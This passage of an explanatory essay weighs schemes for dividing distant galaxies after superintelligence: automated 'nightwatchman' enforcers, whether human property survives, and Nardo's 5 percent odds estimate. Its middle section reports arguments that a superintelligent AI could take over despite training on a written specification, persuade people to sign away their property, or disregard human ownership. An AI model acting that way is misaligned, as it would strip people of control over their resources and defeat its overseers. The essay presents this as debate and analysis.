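But the system would have to be almost perfect. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, over all colonies and all time, to be far below one. With at least 10^21 stars within reach, and one independent nightwatchman at each, the chance of failure at any one star would have to be far less than one in 10^21. A single flaw could ruin every colony at once if all the nightwatchmen were identical, but using different designs would create more chances for one of them to be faulty.

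A code could hold back moral progress if it were hard to change and would invite abuse if it were easy to change. The expansion of space would eventually stop updates from reaching distant settlements. The enforcer must also know what counts as a violation, and according to a comment on *AI 2040 Plan A*, a ban on torture requires deciding which experiences are bad. The surveillance would have to cover at least every large industrial site, which many people would find incompatible with freedom or privacy. Forethought says it would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen could enforce only the narrow code.

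Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect each other. From then on, the expansion of space would protect the Milky Way from nearly all the buyers, but not from any in the Local Group, which gravity holds together. Sellers who care about their security should therefore ask for the whole Local Group. The buyers would give up only a few dozen more galaxies, most of them small.

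An enforcer would also affect the bargain. A commenter on the earlier night-watchman proposal observed that war is now the last resort when countries disagree, so a ban on war would require a different fallback. On Earth, the fallback could be that everyone keeps what they own. Nobody owns the distant galaxies, so whoever wrote the enforcer's rules would have to choose what each country gets if they fail to agree, and that choice can determine most of the result. A country that expected to do well without an enforcer might refuse to support one whose rules gave it less.

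### Whether property would survive at all

All these arrangements assume that people will still own things after superintelligence arrives. In January 2026, Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, argued that this is very unlikely. Property depends on somebody with the power to protect it, and a superintelligent AI would overturn the present system of power. The Aztecs' great wealth did not protect them from the better-armed Spanish. Even an AI that formally respected ownership could probably persuade people to sign everything away. Several AI systems might respect one another's property but not that of humans, much as people ignore the trees that dogs mark as their territory. Lermen adds that an AI that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it was built.

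Scott Alexander replied that the survival of property is one of many possible futures and worth considering. He agrees that nobody gets any galaxies if the AI does not share human aims. An AI devoted to the moral good might well redistribute everything, but he thinks such an AI would be very hard to build and that companies are not trying to build one. They train their systems to follow a written specification and act roughly like a good remote employee, serving users, obeying the law and deferring to a board. If that training works, the new economy would grow out of the old one. The people in charge would mostly be rich and want to keep the existing order, and nobody would have much time to replace it.

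Lermen answered that these specifications are for chatbots, and that training a system on a text does not make it want to follow the text when it could take over instead. Other critics accepted that AI might obey its makers but doubted that ordinary shareholders would benefit, because the few people writing the instructions could keep control for themselves. *Dos Capital* points out the irony that one forecast of privately owned galaxies also calls for heavy wealth taxes, which don't fully respect private property.

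Some writers think AI systems would respect human property if they had property of their own. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that they would come to rely on the property system and would not want to undermine it by robbing or killing humans. They might also fear being the next victims. *AI Rights for Human Safety* reaches a similar conclusion with game theory. In its model, humans and AI systems each do best by destroying the other first, even though the conflict harms both. Rights to own property, make contracts and sue would let both gain more from a long series of small trades. These writers disagree with Lermen largely over whether AI systems could take everything from humans without making their own property less secure. If they could, their respect for one another's contracts would not help the people selling galaxies.

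Lermen's argument does the most damage to plans in which people buy galaxies with wealth they own today. A deal made later, by whoever then held power, would not depend on present shares or bank accounts, but the weaker side would still need some reason to believe that the stronger side would keep its promises.

### Nardo's odds

Nardo's estimate that a stratified utopia has about a 5 percent chance combines four premises:

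| Premise | Chance | Reasons for | Reasons against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources go to those who value them most | 75% | Markets, bargaining and even war tend this way | Humanity dies out first, or the division gives each side what it most dreads |
| Mundane and exotic values have similar influence | 50% | Many people hold both, and those with exotic values have unusual wealth and influence | One set of values dominates, or AI systems or aliens want the galaxies too |
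| The two sides still want different resources | 45% | Sacred places cannot move, and an early division leaves little time for change | Reflection or competition makes modest wants grow |
| The division lasts | 30% | Binding contracts and strong defences | Nobody can enforce the contracts, or attack is easier than defence |

Multiplying the four figures gives 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.3, or about 0.05. Nardo calls this a naive multiplication and says he could easily change his mind. The figures are judgments based on lists of considerations, without data or a formal model. In a reply to a critic, he put the chance at 5 to 10 percent. The critic expected any real war over the cosmos to end with one winner taking everything, which would lower the first figure.

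Multiplying the figures is correct only if each is the probability that its premise holds, given that the earlier premises hold. These probabilities are hard to judge because the premises affect each other. Dividing the universe early makes it more likely that the two sides still want different things when they divide it, but it also leaves more time for their wants to change, which makes the division less likely to last. A reliable enforcer would raise the last figure more than any of the others.

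For people deciding whether to sign, the last figure matters most, because the other three concern whether such a deal would ever be offered. If the division has a 30 percent chance of lasting, and the sellers lose everything if it fails, the full trade in Nardo's example gives them an expected utility of 30. Refusing would give them 50.5 if their half of everything were secure. But if what they kept also had only a 30 percent chance of lasting, refusing would give them an expected utility of only about 15, and the trade would be better.
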